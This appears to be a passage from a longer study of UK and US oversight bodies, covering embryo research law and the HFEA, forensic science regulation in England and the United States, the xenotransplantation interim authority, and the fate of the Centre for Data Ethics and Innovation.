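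Powell's position divided his own side. The chairman of the Association of Lawyers for the Defence of the Unborn withdrew his support because the bill would let doctors discard embryos with genetic defects. The scientists saw an opportunity and began to present embryo research as a way to prevent inherited disease. An April 1985 opinion poll suggested that this could work, as support for the research rose from 32% to 51% when pollsters asked whether people would favour it if it helped to eliminate genetic diseases. Powell's allies challenged the scientists to name actual projects. According to Theodosiou and Johnson, this challenge is one reason why researchers took up the technique seriously from 1986.

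In April 1990, five days before the decisive vote in the Commons, a team led by Robert Winston at Hammersmith Hospital announced the first pregnancies after embryo testing. Winston thought the news had decisively changed opinion in Parliament. It probably helped in the Commons, where Clarke and other MPs discussed it at length. David Steel, a former leader of the Liberal Party, read the House an argument from the mother of a boy with muscular dystrophy that a ban would stop research on testing embryos while still allowing parents to abort an affected foetus months later. But the Lords had voted to allow research before Winston's announcement, so it cannot explain the whole change since 1985. Five years of lobbying, which had made inherited disease the centre of the debate, must explain much of it.

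### Two versions of one clause

Most of those involved wanted a statute of some kind, but the government took six years to produce one. In December 1986 it issued a second consultation paper, which drew almost 200 detailed replies. Lord Skelmersdale, the health minister in the Lords, told peers that about 70% of those who replied wanted an independent licensing authority, 6% wanted the health secretary to take direct control, and only 3% preferred to keep regulation voluntary. The 70% included the Voluntary Licensing Authority, which was therefore asking ministers to replace it.

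A White Paper followed in November 1987, proposing a statutory licensing authority with a lay chairman and at least half its members from outside medicine and the relevant sciences. Ministers left the decision on research to Parliament. The bill would contain two alternative clauses, one allowing research under licence and the other in effect banning it, and members of both Houses would vote according to conscience. Skelmersdale told peers that he made "no apology" for moving cautiously on deeply personal moral questions.

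Disagreement about embryos was a more important cause of the delay than complacency about the voluntary scheme. The voluntary authority may have made it easier for ministers to delay, as Dunlop's committee on medicines had done, because they had less reason to hurry while somebody was supervising the clinics. But in 1985, while the authority was starting work, the same government took only months to ban commercial surrogacy agencies, because almost everyone agreed that they were wrong. The delay also suited the scientists, since a free vote on research in 1985 might well have produced a permanent ban.

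At the end of 1988, by Braude's account, the Voluntary Licensing Authority changed its name to the Interim Licensing Authority. The new name reflected its founders' constant intention that it be temporary, and reminded ministers that they had promised a successor. In October 1989 the MP Harriet Harman asked whether the government would give the body a statutory basis. The health minister David Mellor answered that he would bring in legislation "at the earliest opportunity" (Hansard (1989)).

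The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Bill began in the House of Lords with two versions of the clause, one allowing embryo research and one banning it. Peers chose to allow research. The government had no collective view, but the Leader of the Commons, Sir Geoffrey Howe, tabled amendments that would restore the ban so that MPs had the same free choice. On 23 April 1990 Clarke set out the arguments and said that he personally could not regard an early embryo as a person whom the criminal law must protect. Ann Winterton, who opposed research, asked whether doctors could still test embryos if MPs voted for the ban. Clarke thought they could, but added that Winston would say he could never have developed the test without research. MPs voted to allow research, and the bill became law that November.

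Both versions of the clause provided for a statutory authority to license IVF clinics, so the voluntary body would be replaced by a statutory one either way, and the vote of conscience decided only whether research would continue. The promise of a regulator did affect how MPs voted on research. In *The embryo as moral work object*, Ehrich, Williams and Farsides (2008) consider that promise crucial to the passage of the Act, because it let members who were uneasy about research support it on condition that a publicly accountable body controlled it. The voluntary authority had also shown MPs a working system of licences, visits and a time limit, and five years of research without a major scandal.

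### What the Act added

The 1990 Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which took over from the interim body in 1991. The UK government later described the Act as the first law anywhere to regulate both assisted reproduction and human embryo research. The most important difference from the voluntary scheme was that the Act made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence, so a doctor who lost a licence now had to stop this work.

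The Act also covered more treatments than the voluntary authority, which had dealt with IVF. Donor insemination was more common than IVF and was thought to produce between 1,500 and 2,000 babies a year. Anyone who stored eggs or sperm, or used donated ones in treatment, now needed a licence. The law did not cover GIFT when the eggs and sperm came from the couple themselves, because no embryo existed outside the body. A doctor could therefore still put several of a patient's own eggs into her fallopian tube without a licence, with much the same risk of a multiple birth that had led the voluntary authority to oppose Craft.

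Parliament wrote some limits into the Act so that the new authority could not relax them. No licence could allow anyone to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appeared, place a human embryo in an animal, or replace an embryo's nucleus, which was how MPs expected cloning to work. The authority could approve a research project only if it seemed necessary or desirable for one of the listed purposes, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage. The first draft of the bill would also have allowed research simply to increase knowledge about how embryos form and develop, but Parliament narrowed that provision.

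Within those limits the authority had wide freedom. It could issue binding directions to clinics and revoke the licence of any clinic that disobeyed. It also had to write a code of practice. Breaking the code was not an offence, but the authority could consider a breach when deciding whether to revoke a licence. The code kept the limit of three embryos or eggs in each treatment, so a clinic that followed Craft's old practice would now risk closure. Montgomery observed that Parliament had created a place to continue the moral arguments rather than settling them. He also noted that the Act gave clinics few ways to challenge the authority's decisions. The authority itself reheard cases on appeal, and the courts would consider only points of law.

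Ministers appointed the new authority's members and could alter some of its powers by regulation, and it had to send them an annual report to lay before Parliament. The old authority had answered to the MRC and the college, both of which had strong reasons to want the research to continue.

The HFEA received applications from 157 centres in its first year. Its chairman, Colin Campbell, announced the results in July 1992, and The Independent's *Sub-standard fertility clinics refused licences* (1992) reported them. The authority had refused licences at four centres, for two clinics and two research projects, because their standards fell too far below its code. It closed one clinic that was using fresh sperm without testing the donors for HIV. Other centres received provisional licences on condition that they corrected less serious faults. Campbell said he would consider naming the clinics that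 had failed, and might publish a league table of success rates if the data were good enough.

Four refusals among 157 centres is under 3%. The rate may have been low because the voluntary years had already brought most clinics up to standard, or because the new authority was cautious about closing clinics with patients mid-treatment. The inspectors had not yet finished their first round of visits, so more refusals could have followed. The case of the untested donors is clearer evidence that the law had added something, because the HFEA could make the clinic stop, whereas anyone who noticed the danger before 1991 could only have asked it to.

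### Plans to merge or abolish the HFEA

Governments have twice tried to end the HFEA as a separate body. In 2007 ministers published a draft bill that would have merged it with the Human Tissue Authority, which regulates the use of organs and bodies, to form a Regulatory Authority for Tissue and Embryos. A joint committee of both Houses examined the draft (House of Commons Library, 2008). The committee heard from clinics and scientists who feared a merged body would lose specialist knowledge, and it advised against the merger. Ministers dropped the plan, and in 2008 Parliament updated the law on embryos but kept the HFEA.

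The coalition government that took office in 2010 wanted fewer public bodies in health. It proposed to divide the HFEA's work between the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and clinics in England, and a new regulator of health research. The Public Bodies Act 2011 allowed ministers to do this by order, but only after consulting. Most respondents opposed the plan, and in January 2013 ministers decided to keep the HFEA and look for savings in how it worked.

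When ministers closed the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group in 1984, few scientists still needed its approval to defend their work. Fertility doctors and embryo researchers still needed the HFEA, because its licence made their work legal and they could point to it when asked who enforced the limits set by Parliament.

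## Forensic science oversight in England and Wales and in the United States

Police forces and forensic laboratories in England and Wales needed a regulator less than fertility clinics did, because nobody was trying to ban their work. Ministers proposed legal powers for the Forensic Science Regulator in 2013, but Parliament did not grant them until 2021. The United States set up a comparable body in 2013 and let it lapse in 2017.

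Forensic science is scientific work for criminal investigations and trials, such as matching DNA, measuring drugs in a driver's blood or recovering messages from a phone. Judges and juries can rarely check it themselves. The barrister James Miller, in *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* (2026), cites an analysis of 218 Court of Appeal rulings from 2010 to 2016. In the cases where the court found a conviction unsafe, about a third of the misleading evidence was forensic.

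### A regulator without powers

The Forensic Science Service, a government laboratory, once did most forensic work for the police in England and Wales. As private laboratories began to compete with it, the Home Office, the department responsible for policing, wanted someone to set standards for all of them. It created the post of Forensic Science Regulator in 2007, and Andrew Rennison became the first Regulator in 2008. The Regulator was a single official with a small staff and no statutory powers. The post became more important in 2012, when the government closed the Forensic Science Service and left the work to private companies and the police forces' own units.

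The Regulator first published codes of practice in 2011. They relied on accreditation, in which an outside body checks an organisation against an international standard. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), a non-profit company funded by the fees it charges, carries out these checks. A laboratory has to show that it has tested its methods and found them reliable, that its staff are competent and that it follows written procedures. UKAS then returns every year and repeats the full assessment every four years, according to its chief executive's evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025).

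The Regulator gave each kind of work a deadline for accreditation. Units that extracted data from phones and computers had until October 2017, fingerprint bureaux until October 2018 and crime-scene teams until October 2020. Private laboratories had a strong reason to comply because police forces could refuse to buy from unaccredited ones, but the forces' own units had no customers to lose. Many forces missed the deadline for digital work. A summary of a 2019 Lords committee report, UK Parliament's *Forensic science and the criminal justice system*, described some police authorities taking most forensic work in-house and sending some of the rest to unregulated firms. The main hold-outs were therefore public bodies, the same police forces whose buying power was supposed to make the scheme work.

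Gillian Tully, who became Regulator in 2014, reported each year on gaps in meeting required standards. One of her annual reports found that fewer than a third of crime-scene investigators met the standard required even for straightforward scenes, according to The Justice Gap's *Forensic science quality on a 'knife-edge'*. She urgently called for legislation.

The progress of fingerprint bureaux gave Tully some evidence that a law would help. In 2018 ministers put a European rule into British law by making regulations that required laboratories handling DNA profiles and fingerprints to be accredited. The bureaux then moved faster towards accreditation. In her *Annual Report 17 November 2017* (2019), Tully credited both the "legislative imperative" and national technical support. By 2025 more than 90% of fingerprint comparison complied with the Regulator's code, compared with a third of the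 work on digital devices, which no such regulation covered. Digital work is also newer, more varied and growing much faster, which must explain part of the gap.

The Regulator could also put pressure on laboratories through the courts. By 2019 court rules required experts to confirm that they had followed their profession's code of conduct, which for forensic scientists was the Regulator's. The Regulator also advised unaccredited laboratories to give the court the information it needed to judge their reliability, according to the UK government's *Forensics implementation plan* (2019). This worked only if someone in court questioned the evidence. Prosecutors decided whether to use it, and cuts to legal aid made it harder for defendants to pay for an expert to challenge it.

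### Eight years of promises

The Home Office consulted on legal powers for the Regulator in November 2013, and ministers committed to the idea again in their 2016 forensic science strategy. In the next Parliament, the Conservative MP Chris Green introduced a private member's bill to grant the powers, but it did not become law.

In 2017 the police began to investigate whether staff at Randox Testing Services, a toxicology company in Manchester, had manipulated the data used to check that its drug tests were reliable. The government told Parliament that November that about 10,000 criminal cases might be affected, most of them traffic offences such as drug-driving. Tully had no legal right to demand the company's records and had to rely on its co-operation and on the police.

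The Randox case strengthened the argument for powers of investigation. It was weaker evidence for compulsory accreditation, because the company was already accredited at the time of the suspected manipulation. An assessor who visits once a year can check whether a laboratory has proper procedures, but can easily miss an employee who falsifies results. The Regulator was still dealing with the case seven years later, when he had to set out his next steps on Randox and an earlier company, Trimega Laboratories, after Greater Manchester Police issued a new statement in November 2024.

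In May 2019 the Lords Science and Technology Committee recommended that the government urgently give the Regulator statutory powers. Tully repeated the request in a warning that The Justice Gap's *Threat to forensics 'close to existential', says regulator* described as her most strongly worded. Each session the Commons holds a random ballot for the right to introduce bills with a realistic chance of debate. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, won a place in early 2020 and used it to introduce a bill giving the Regulator these powers. The bill originally also covered the government's strategy on biometrics (such as face recognition), but MPs removed that part. Ministers supported the rest, and the *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2021.

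Nobody influential opposed the change in those eight years. Ministers had dropped the pesticides bill because they thought the voluntary scheme was working. Home Office ministers conceded that the voluntary forensic scheme was not working, but still found no time for a short, uncontroversial bill. The lack of opposition may have contributed to the delay, because a government gets little credit for a law that everyone supports. Ministers could also answer critics with another promise, which took up no parliamentary time. The delay weakened the threat of legislation, since a police force that missed a deadline in 2017 had little reason to think that a law was near.

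### What the Act added

Gary Pugh became Regulator in May 2021, thirteen years after the office was created, and spent about two years writing the statutory code and getting it approved. He told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that when he asked whom he was supposed to regulate, nobody knew, because there was no list or register of the organisations doing forensic work.

The Act requires the Regulator to publish a code of practice, which takes effect only after the Home Secretary and both Houses of Parliament approve it. The code kept the 2011 model, but the Act required the Regulator to define each forensic activity separately. Pugh defined 51 activities and at first applied the code to 34. An organisation must name a senior person who answers for its compliance. Its experts must declare whether their work complied and, if it did not, explain what they did to reduce the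 risk. Courts may take a failure to comply into account. Prosecutors treat compliance as a sign of reliability, and the same rules apply to defence experts, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator's Code*.

If the Regulator has reason to suspect that the way someone carries out an activity creates a substantial risk of harming an investigation or a trial, he can demand information and documents, and can seek an injunction if the person refuses. If he believes the risk exists, he can serve a compliance notice, which sets out what the person must put right and can forbid the activity until they have done so. The recipient can appeal to a tribunal. Breaking the code is not a crime, and it does not by itself allow the Regulator to act. Most of the Act took effect in July 2022, but the Regulator could not serve compliance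 notices until the code came into force on 2 October 2023.

Pugh defended the focus on risk by citing the largest failure he had handled, at a company that tested drivers' blood for drugs. The company reported the problem itself, and his investigation led to the withdrawal of 1,700 prosecutions. It was fully accredited, but as with Randox, accreditation had not prevented the failure. The company also appeared to comply with the code, so a regulator who could act only on breaches of the code might have missed the problem.

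### The record since October 2023

The Regulator measures compliance by asking organisations what share of their casework meets the code. Results for DNA and fingerprints are good. Four activities scored below 50% in both 2023 and 2025, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2024* (2026), which covers the year to July 2025:

| Activity | Compliance in 2023 | Compliance in 2025 |
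|---|---|---|
| Examining crime scenes | 43% | 40% |
| Extracting data from phones, computers and other devices | 19% | 33% |
| Specialist video work | 2% | 19% |
| Technical audio work | 9% | 2% |

The law has not yet greatly changed these figures. The rises for devices and video may come mostly from a new method of calculation, because the 2023 survey marked down an entire activity if one part failed. The fall for audio is probably due to units choosing a permitted alternative to accreditation. Three other activities, including explosives analysis, fell from above 90% to below 50%, while three that had been below 50% in 2023 rose above 50%. The number of activities scoring at least 75% fell from 22 of 34 to 19 of 33. Only 80 of the 136 organisations signed up to the survey system responded.

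Low compliance figures can also mean that the Regulator knows more. Some police digital units told Pugh that others in their force were ignoring the code. He then wrote to each force's accountable person and asked about everyone doing such work. Measured compliance fell because the figures now included units he had not known about.

In October 2023 Pugh learned of poor results in tests of experts who estimate a vehicle's speed from video footage, often in fatal collision cases. No organisation was accredited for this work. He wrote to all 48 organisations he could find that did it, and used the Act to require some of them to supply information. Fifteen police organisations stopped the work immediately, and he told them to review their past cases. In August 2024 he published a list of the risks so that lawyers and judges would know what to ask. Much of the work moved to other police forces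 and private companies, whose standards his successor, Marc Bailey, was still investigating in December 2025.

The Regulator obtained all this largely through letters, publicity and requests for information. He issued five formal demands for information in the year to July 2025, two of them to give organisations a legally safe way to share sensitive case files. By then he had never issued a compliance notice. Pugh said that most organisations co-operated without one, and the self-reporting figures support this: 77% of that year's 183 reports of possible problems came from the organisations responsible. The threat of a notice may explain some of this co-operation. That threat will weaken if several more years pass without a notice, particularly in police digital units that have already ignored voluntary deadlines.

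The Regulator also had only nine staff and a budget of £944,875 in 2024–25, and 245 reports of problems were still open at the end of that year, including 40 from before the Act. Bailey told peers that his budget had since grown by about 20% and his team to 14. He thought his powers adequate, but would have liked a formal right of inspection and penalties that rose with the size of the organisation, so that a large company could not ignore them. Lawyers have made few challenges to evidence under the code so far, and Pugh expected police forces to take the code more seriously once the Court of Appeal had ruled on some challenges.

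Bailey's point about large companies became pressing in February 2026, when the Lords committee reported that one company, Eurofins, supplied more than 80% of the forensic services that police forces outsourced. The committee warned that the Regulator might be unwilling to punish a near-monopoly, according to Wired-Gov's *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making*. If a compliance notice stopped Eurofins from doing an important type of test, few other laboratories could take over. Ordering a police force to stop testing is almost as difficult, because it must still investigate crimes.

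The code has become less strict about accrediting crime-scene work. The first version required separate inspections of 149 sites that deployed crime-scene investigators, even where sites belonged to the same force and followed the same procedures. The second version, in force since October 2025, requires one accreditation for each force's department. It also removed the accreditation requirement for crime scenes until April 2027 to give forces time to prepare for new rules. A *Regulator's Notification* (2026) has since changed the arrangements again. The changes should save policing about £1 million a year, but the deadline, first set for October 2020, has slipped by more than six years as a result.

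### The American commission

In 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, after more than two years of work and testimony from over 80 witnesses. The committee found that many common techniques had never been properly tested. It urged Congress to create an independent federal agency for forensic science, outside the Justice Department because that department's main job is enforcing the law. Congress held hearings, and Senator Patrick Leahy introduced bills that would have put a new office in the Justice Department despite the committee's advice, but none passed.

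In 2013 the Justice Department and NIST, acting without Congress, signed an agreement that created two bodies. The National Commission on Forensic Science would advise the Attorney General on policy, and a network of committees at NIST would work on technical standards. The Deputy Attorney General and the director of NIST co-chaired the commission, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *National Commission on Forensic Science*. Its members included scientists, judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and laboratory staff.

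The commission's founding charter, dated 23 April 2013, gave it two years. A 1972 law limits federal advisory committees to that term unless an official renews their charter. The commission first met in February 2014, more than nine months after the date of its charter. It adopted little of substance until 2015, when Attorney General Eric Holder renewed the charter for another two years.

The National Commission on Forensic Science had adopted 43 documents by April 2017, according to its final report, *Reflecting Back—Looking Toward the Future* (2017). Twenty were recommendations to the Attorney General, and the other 23 set out members' views for anyone to use. The Justice Department told its prosecutors to rely on accredited laboratories where practicable. It also adopted a revised version of the commission's code of professional conduct for its own laboratories and changed its grant programme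 rules to support accreditation at other laboratories.

None of this bound the state and local laboratories that do most American forensic work, although some of their directors adopted recommendations voluntarily. In 2014 the department accepted a recommendation for a national survey of who was doing forensic analysis, but the survey was still unfinished when the commission closed, so American officials lacked the same basic list that Pugh had found missing in England.

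The commission's most serious dispute was over discovery, the exchange of evidence between the two sides before trial. In January 2015 members were ready to vote on a draft that asked the department's laboratories to open their files to defence lawyers, even where federal rules did not require it. Officials ruled the subject outside the commission's remit and tried to block the vote. Jed Rakoff of New York, the only federal judge on the commission, resigned in protest. Sally Yates, who had just become Deputy Attorney General, reversed the ruling, and Rakoff returned. The commission approved the recommendation, and in January 2017 the department issued new guidance to prosecutors, as *The Justice Department's Explanation for the End of the National Commission* (2017) recounts.

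Rakoff's protest succeeded because it embarrassed a department whose leaders wanted the commission to be credible. A later Deputy Attorney General who cared less about the commission's credibility could have let him resign.

### Closure by doing nothing

On 10 April 2017, at the commission's last meeting, Andrew Goldsmith, a senior department official, announced that the new Attorney General, Jeff Sessions, would not renew its charter. The commission ended when the charter expired on 23 April, so Sessions did not have to abolish it, consult anyone or explain his decision to Congress.

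Goldsmith praised the members' work on accreditation and discovery, but said that a new administration had to "re-evaluate and realign resources" and that Sessions's priorities were violent crime and the backlog of untested evidence. The department would appoint a senior adviser on forensic science, accept ideas from the public until June, and leave the planning to a subcommittee of its task force on crime. None of this explained why the commission could not continue alongside the new arrangements.

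Prosecutors gave clearer reasons. Bill Fitzpatrick, who chaired the board of the National District Attorneys Association, preferred an office inside the department staffed mostly by scientists. Legal News (2017) reported that prosecutors complained the commission had grown unwieldy and often ignored their concerns. The complaint about size has some merit, since the commission had 32 members and took a long time to produce anything. But a minority could block a draft, because approval required a two-thirds majority. At the final meeting, two drafts fell short of that majority, including one on how experts should use statistics in court.

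Before the meeting, six of the commission's scientists had written to ask Sessions to renew the commission. Critics objected mainly that the replacement would be internal and, according to Costakes (2017) in *Department of Justice to End National Commission on Forensic Science*, would not include independent scientists. Rakoff thought it "unrealistic" to expect objective standards from bodies based solely in the Justice Department, according to Criminal Legal News' *Trump Administration Kills Obama's Forensic Evidence Reliability Reform Efforts*. The Academy's committee had given a similar warning in 2009. Later in 2017, the department chose as its adviser Ted Hunt, a Missouri prosecutor who had been a member of the commission. It later published rules on what its own experts may claim in testimony, so some reform continued, but the department set the terms.

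### Ministers, prosecutors and NIST

Before 2021 the English Regulator had no more legal protection than the American commission, and a Home Secretary could have closed the office. But the office had no expiry date, so a minister would have had to decide to close it and defend that decision after Randox. The commission had to be renewed every two years. Its second deadline came little more than ten weeks into a new Attorney General's term, when the official who had last renewed it had long since left. The English office survived changes of government partly because no party considered it a rival's project. Labour created it, Conservative ministers backed the bill that a Labour MP introduced, and in April 2025 a Labour minister told MPs that the party had fully supported the Act in opposition (Parallel Parliament's *Draft Forensic Science Regulator Draft Code of Practice 2025 (Version 2) Debate*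 (2025)).

The sponsoring departments also had different interests. The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes and runs the laboratories of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, so following a recommendation to open laboratory files would have meant helping its opponents in court. The Home Office does not prosecute but is responsible for the police, and its conflict of interest took the form of neglect. Pugh found that the Home Office had no process for deciding what money and staff he needed, and no framework agreement setting out his relationship with it. He drafted an agreement, which was still unpublished in December 2025. The Home Office employs his successor's staff.

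The statute has therefore protected the Regulator from closure, but the Home Office still controls its budget. This conflict of interest may grow, because ministers plan a national forensic service within a new National Police Service, which Miller expects to be fully in place only after 2034. The Home Office would then be responsible for both the country's largest forensic provider and the official who regulates it. The forensic scientist Angela Gallop has objected that the plan puts forensic science firmly within policing and the prosecution, The Justice Gap reported. The Lords committee wanted a "sterile corridor" between forensic science and policing, as in Scotland. Ministers replied in April 2026 by pointing to the Regulator's power to issue compliance notices.

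In the United States, the part of the 2013 agreement that NIST ran survived. NIST, which now also houses the government's AI testing center, is a non-regulatory agency. It develops measurements, reference materials and technical standards, but it cannot inspect a crime laboratory, demand its data or order it to stop work. The Organization of Scientific Area Committees, which NIST set up under the agreement, still brings practitioners and researchers together to review forensic standards and publishes a list of those it approves. Laboratories decide whether to adopt them.

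NIST had several advantages over the commission. It has its own statute and budget, it is in the Commerce Department, and its committees deal with technical methods rather than prosecutors' duties to the defence. Its lack of powers probably helped too, since a prosecutor who disliked a standard on its list could ignore it. The commission had also asked NIST to judge the scientific merit of forensic methods in public. In 2023 NIST published a review concluding that bitemark analysis, the practice of matching a wound to a suspect's teeth, lacked a sufficient scientific foundation. Judges can read that review, but no one in the federal government can use it to stop a state laboratory from offering bitemark evidence.

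## Two UK bodies that never received the powers proposed for them

The Forensic Science Regulator received legal powers after thirteen years without them. British ministers also promised legal powers to two other bodies, one for animal-to-human transplants and one for data and AI, but neither received them. No government introduced a bill for either body, so Parliament never had the chance to reject the plans.

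### Pig organs and the interim authority

Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs, tissues or cells into people, seemed close in the mid-1990s. Human donors were scarce, and in 1992 scientists had created the first pig genetically modified to supply organs for people. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that studies medical ethics, predicted that surgeons would carry out the first pig-to-human transplants in 1996 (Thom, Ayres and Cooper, 2023, *Update on the ethical, legal, and technical challenges of translating xenotransplantation*). The main danger to the public was infection. A pig virus might adapt to a patient and spread to other people, so the patient's consent was not enough to decide whether the operation should go ahead.

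Two groups of experts agreed that xenotransplantation needed national oversight but disagreed about its legal form. In March 1996 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Animal-to-human transplants* recommended a non-statutory advisory committee. A government advisory group under Ian Kennedy, the lawyer who had argued in 1980 that outsiders should help set medical standards, wanted a statutory body. Kennedy's group also concluded that human trials should wait until scientists knew more about rejection, infection and how animal organs would function in people.

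The health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, published the group's report on 16 January 1997 and announced the UK Xenotransplantation Interim Regulatory Authority. He told MPs that it would "regulate this area until a suitable opportunity for primary legislation arises" (Hansard (1997)). Lord Habgood, a former Archbishop of York, agreed to chair it. According to The Pharma Letter's *New xenotransplantation guidelines adopted in UK*, the announcement amounted to a ban on human trials until the authority was in place. Eleven days later the junior minister John Horam said that a bill would follow "when parliamentary time allows", and that Dorrell would legislate promptly if persuaded that a development posed a risk to public health (Hansard (1997)). The Conservatives lost office that May, and the Labour government kept the authority but did not bring in the bill.

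### Four applications

Despite its name, the authority could only advise, and the health department's guidance on applying to it covered only work within the National Health Service. A private hospital like the one where Ian Craft defied the IVF authority could have ignored this one.

No hospital is known to have tried. Companies needed experienced transplant teams, which were mostly in NHS hospitals. Imutran, a Cambridge company owned by the drug firm Novartis, held talks with Harefield Hospital, and two other companies asked the health department for permission to test genetically modified tissues. Progress Educational Trust reported in *First xenotransplantation trials within a year* that the authority was meanwhile preparing strict conditions, including a ban on recipients having children.

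The trials did not happen. The authority received four applications between 1998 and 2003 and approved none, mostly because the applicants had not supplied enough information, according to Wright's *Book Review* (2006) of a legal study of the field. The science had also become less promising. In its third annual report, the authority doubted that anyone could ever protect the public from animal viruses, according to Woolf's *Pig organ transplants 'too risky' for humans* (2001). Progress Educational Trust reported that scientists had identified at least five more pig viruses, and that the public was already nervous after the cattle disease BSE had spread to people. In a lecture summarised in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Xenotransplantation* (2000), Habgood had suggested that animal organs might be only a stopgap until doctors could grow human ones.

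Ministers also began to describe the authority more modestly. Dorrell had told MPs that it would regulate, but in July 2003 the health minister Rosie Winterton said its purpose was to advise the government on particular applications and act as a focal point (Hansard 2003).

The health department had commissioned three reviews for the authority and published the first two, on infection and physiology. Sheila McLean, a Glasgow law professor who had sat on the authority until 2002, wrote the third, on law and ethics, with Laura Williamson. Winterton told MPs that there were no plans to publish it as an official document (Hansard (2003)). In a 2005 book, McLean and Williamson argued that the authority would be "significantly hampered" without statutory backing.

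By then it had little left to do. Its last annual report covered the period to September 2003, and at a meeting in May 2006 it noted that very little was happening in the field. The government disbanded it on 12 December 2006. According to *The regulation of xenotransplantation in the United Kingdom*, new guidance left most of the oversight to research ethics committees, the local panels that review medical studies of all kinds.

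### Why no transplant law followed

The Human Tissue Act 2004, passed while the authority still existed, set up a statutory regulator for the use of human organs and bodies. Ministers could have asked Parliament to cover animal organs in the same Act, so the lack of parliamentary time they had cited does not explain the missing law.

A shortage of work is a better explanation. Four applications in five years would hardly have justified a new regulator, and because the authority was cautious, no transplant took place that might have triggered Dorrell's promise to legislate. Other laws also covered part of the authority's remit. From 2004, British regulations implementing a European directive required clinical trials of medicines, including treatments made from living animal cells, to have the medicines regulator's authorisation.

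The authority could not have produced applicants, but it could have asked for a clause in the human tissue bill covering only the gaps, such as private hospitals and long-term monitoring of recipients. It could also have proposed to stay in existence on paper, with members whom ministers could recall if the research revived.

Xenotransplantation research did revive. In January 2022, surgeons in Maryland transplanted a genetically modified pig's heart into a dying man, who lived for 60 days. Later that year, British specialists held the UK's first symposium of its kind in 20 years. Thom and colleagues, reporting on the symposium, wrote that no UK law prohibits xenotransplantation and that the UK has no framework for it comparable to the one for human organs.

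Nobody has shown that closing the authority injured a patient, and for about fifteen years it would have had almost nothing to oversee. The closure did demonstrably lose expertise, because NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation, has since had to convene a group of transplant doctors, infection specialists and research funders, whose members are listed in its *Report of the ISOU Xenotransplantation Sub Group*. There is still pressure to try animal organs because about 450 people die each year on British transplant waiting lists, according to Ravanan (2026). Critics of the 2006 guidance thought that ethics committees lacked the specialist knowledge to decide on such transplants. The committees have had few of these decisions to make, so the criticism is largely untested.

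### The promise to put data ethics on a statutory footing

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had the opposite problem, because the technology it was set up to consider was spreading quickly. The Conservatives promised a data ethics body in their 2017 manifesto, and the Chancellor funded it in that autumn's Budget. In June 2018 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) consulted on the details. It said it would seek to give the centre a statutory footing "as soon as possible", and called this critical to the centre's independence and authority (*Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation*, 2018).

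Under the proposal, the centre would identify gaps in the rules, promote good practice and advise ministers, while existing regulators kept all powers of enforcement. The only new power the department mentioned was a right to request information from businesses, regulators and public bodies. This was only a possibility for later, and would need further legislation and probably another consultation. A statute would therefore have protected the centre from ministers but given it little power over anyone else.

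The department received more than 100 replies, including some from Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. Most supported putting the centre on a statutory footing. Respondents widely agreed that this should come after a trial period, but agreed much less on which powers the centre needed. Some complained that too many organisations already worked on data and AI. The government was creating two more at the same time, an AI Council of outside experts and an Office for AI staffed by civil servants.

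The government kept its commitment to a statute in its reply that November. Margot James, the digital minister, told MPs that the centre would become "totally independent" of government in due course, and that only on that basis could it become a world-leading authority (Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate*). Ministers also promised to answer the centre's main recommendations within six months and to lay its annual report before Parliament. In the meantime it would be an advisory committee of DCMS. The department's civil servants staffed it, and its chairman, Roger Taylor, had to agree each year's work with the secretary of state (DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018)).

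### From adviser to department unit

Ministers asked about the centre's statutory status again in their 2020 consultation on a National Data Strategy. Policy Connect, a cross-party think tank, supported giving it statutory status. In May 2021 the centre was still waiting for the department to announce a decision (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, *Supporting new approaches to enable trustworthy data sharing and improve data access*, 2021).

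On 10 September 2021, John Whittingdale, the data minister, said that the centre's main job would now be to put the government's data and AI policy into practice. He considered its status as an expert committee "adequate" for that job and did not plan a statute. The centre would also stop reporting to Parliament separately from the department (UK Parliament). His reasoning was consistent, because a body that criticises government policy needs independence more than one that carries it out. But ministers had chosen the new job themselves, so the change of role was part of the decision to give up on an independent centre, not an outside reason for it.

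Whittingdale appointed a new advisory board, with Edwina Dunn as interim chair while he looked for a permanent one. Two years later the board still had an interim chair, by then the Cambridge computer scientist Neil Lawrence.

In 2023 the government turned its attention to the most advanced AI models. It set up a £100 million Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the UK institute, and began to plan an international summit on AI safety. The centre was now in the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its staff contributed their expertise to the summit. At the board's last meeting, on 5 September, members worried that this would slow the centre's work on algorithms in public services. They raised the centre's future support with Whittingdale, who attended as a guest (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023)).

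The board closed four days later without a public announcement. The department said that members had served fixed terms and that it would now consult a broader group of experts. The terms had ended, but that does not explain why ministers appointed nobody new. Lawrence told The Record, in *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, that nobody had discussed the decision with him. A former senior official at the centre, speaking anonymously, said that the centre was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, and that ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". Former insiders have some reason to blame ministers, but the board's minutes and the 2021 statement both support this account.

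In February 2024 the centre was renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit "to more accurately reflect its mission" (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit). It had about 33 staff that spring. When an MP asked whether it would get a new advisory board, the minister Julia Lopez replied that it was a directorate of the department (Parallel Parliament). In January 2025, under Labour, the department split the unit's work among three teams. The Government Digital Service took over its work on public sector algorithms, the AI Opportunities Unit took over methods for checking AI products, and the Digital Inclusion team took over research on public attitudes (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology*, 2025).

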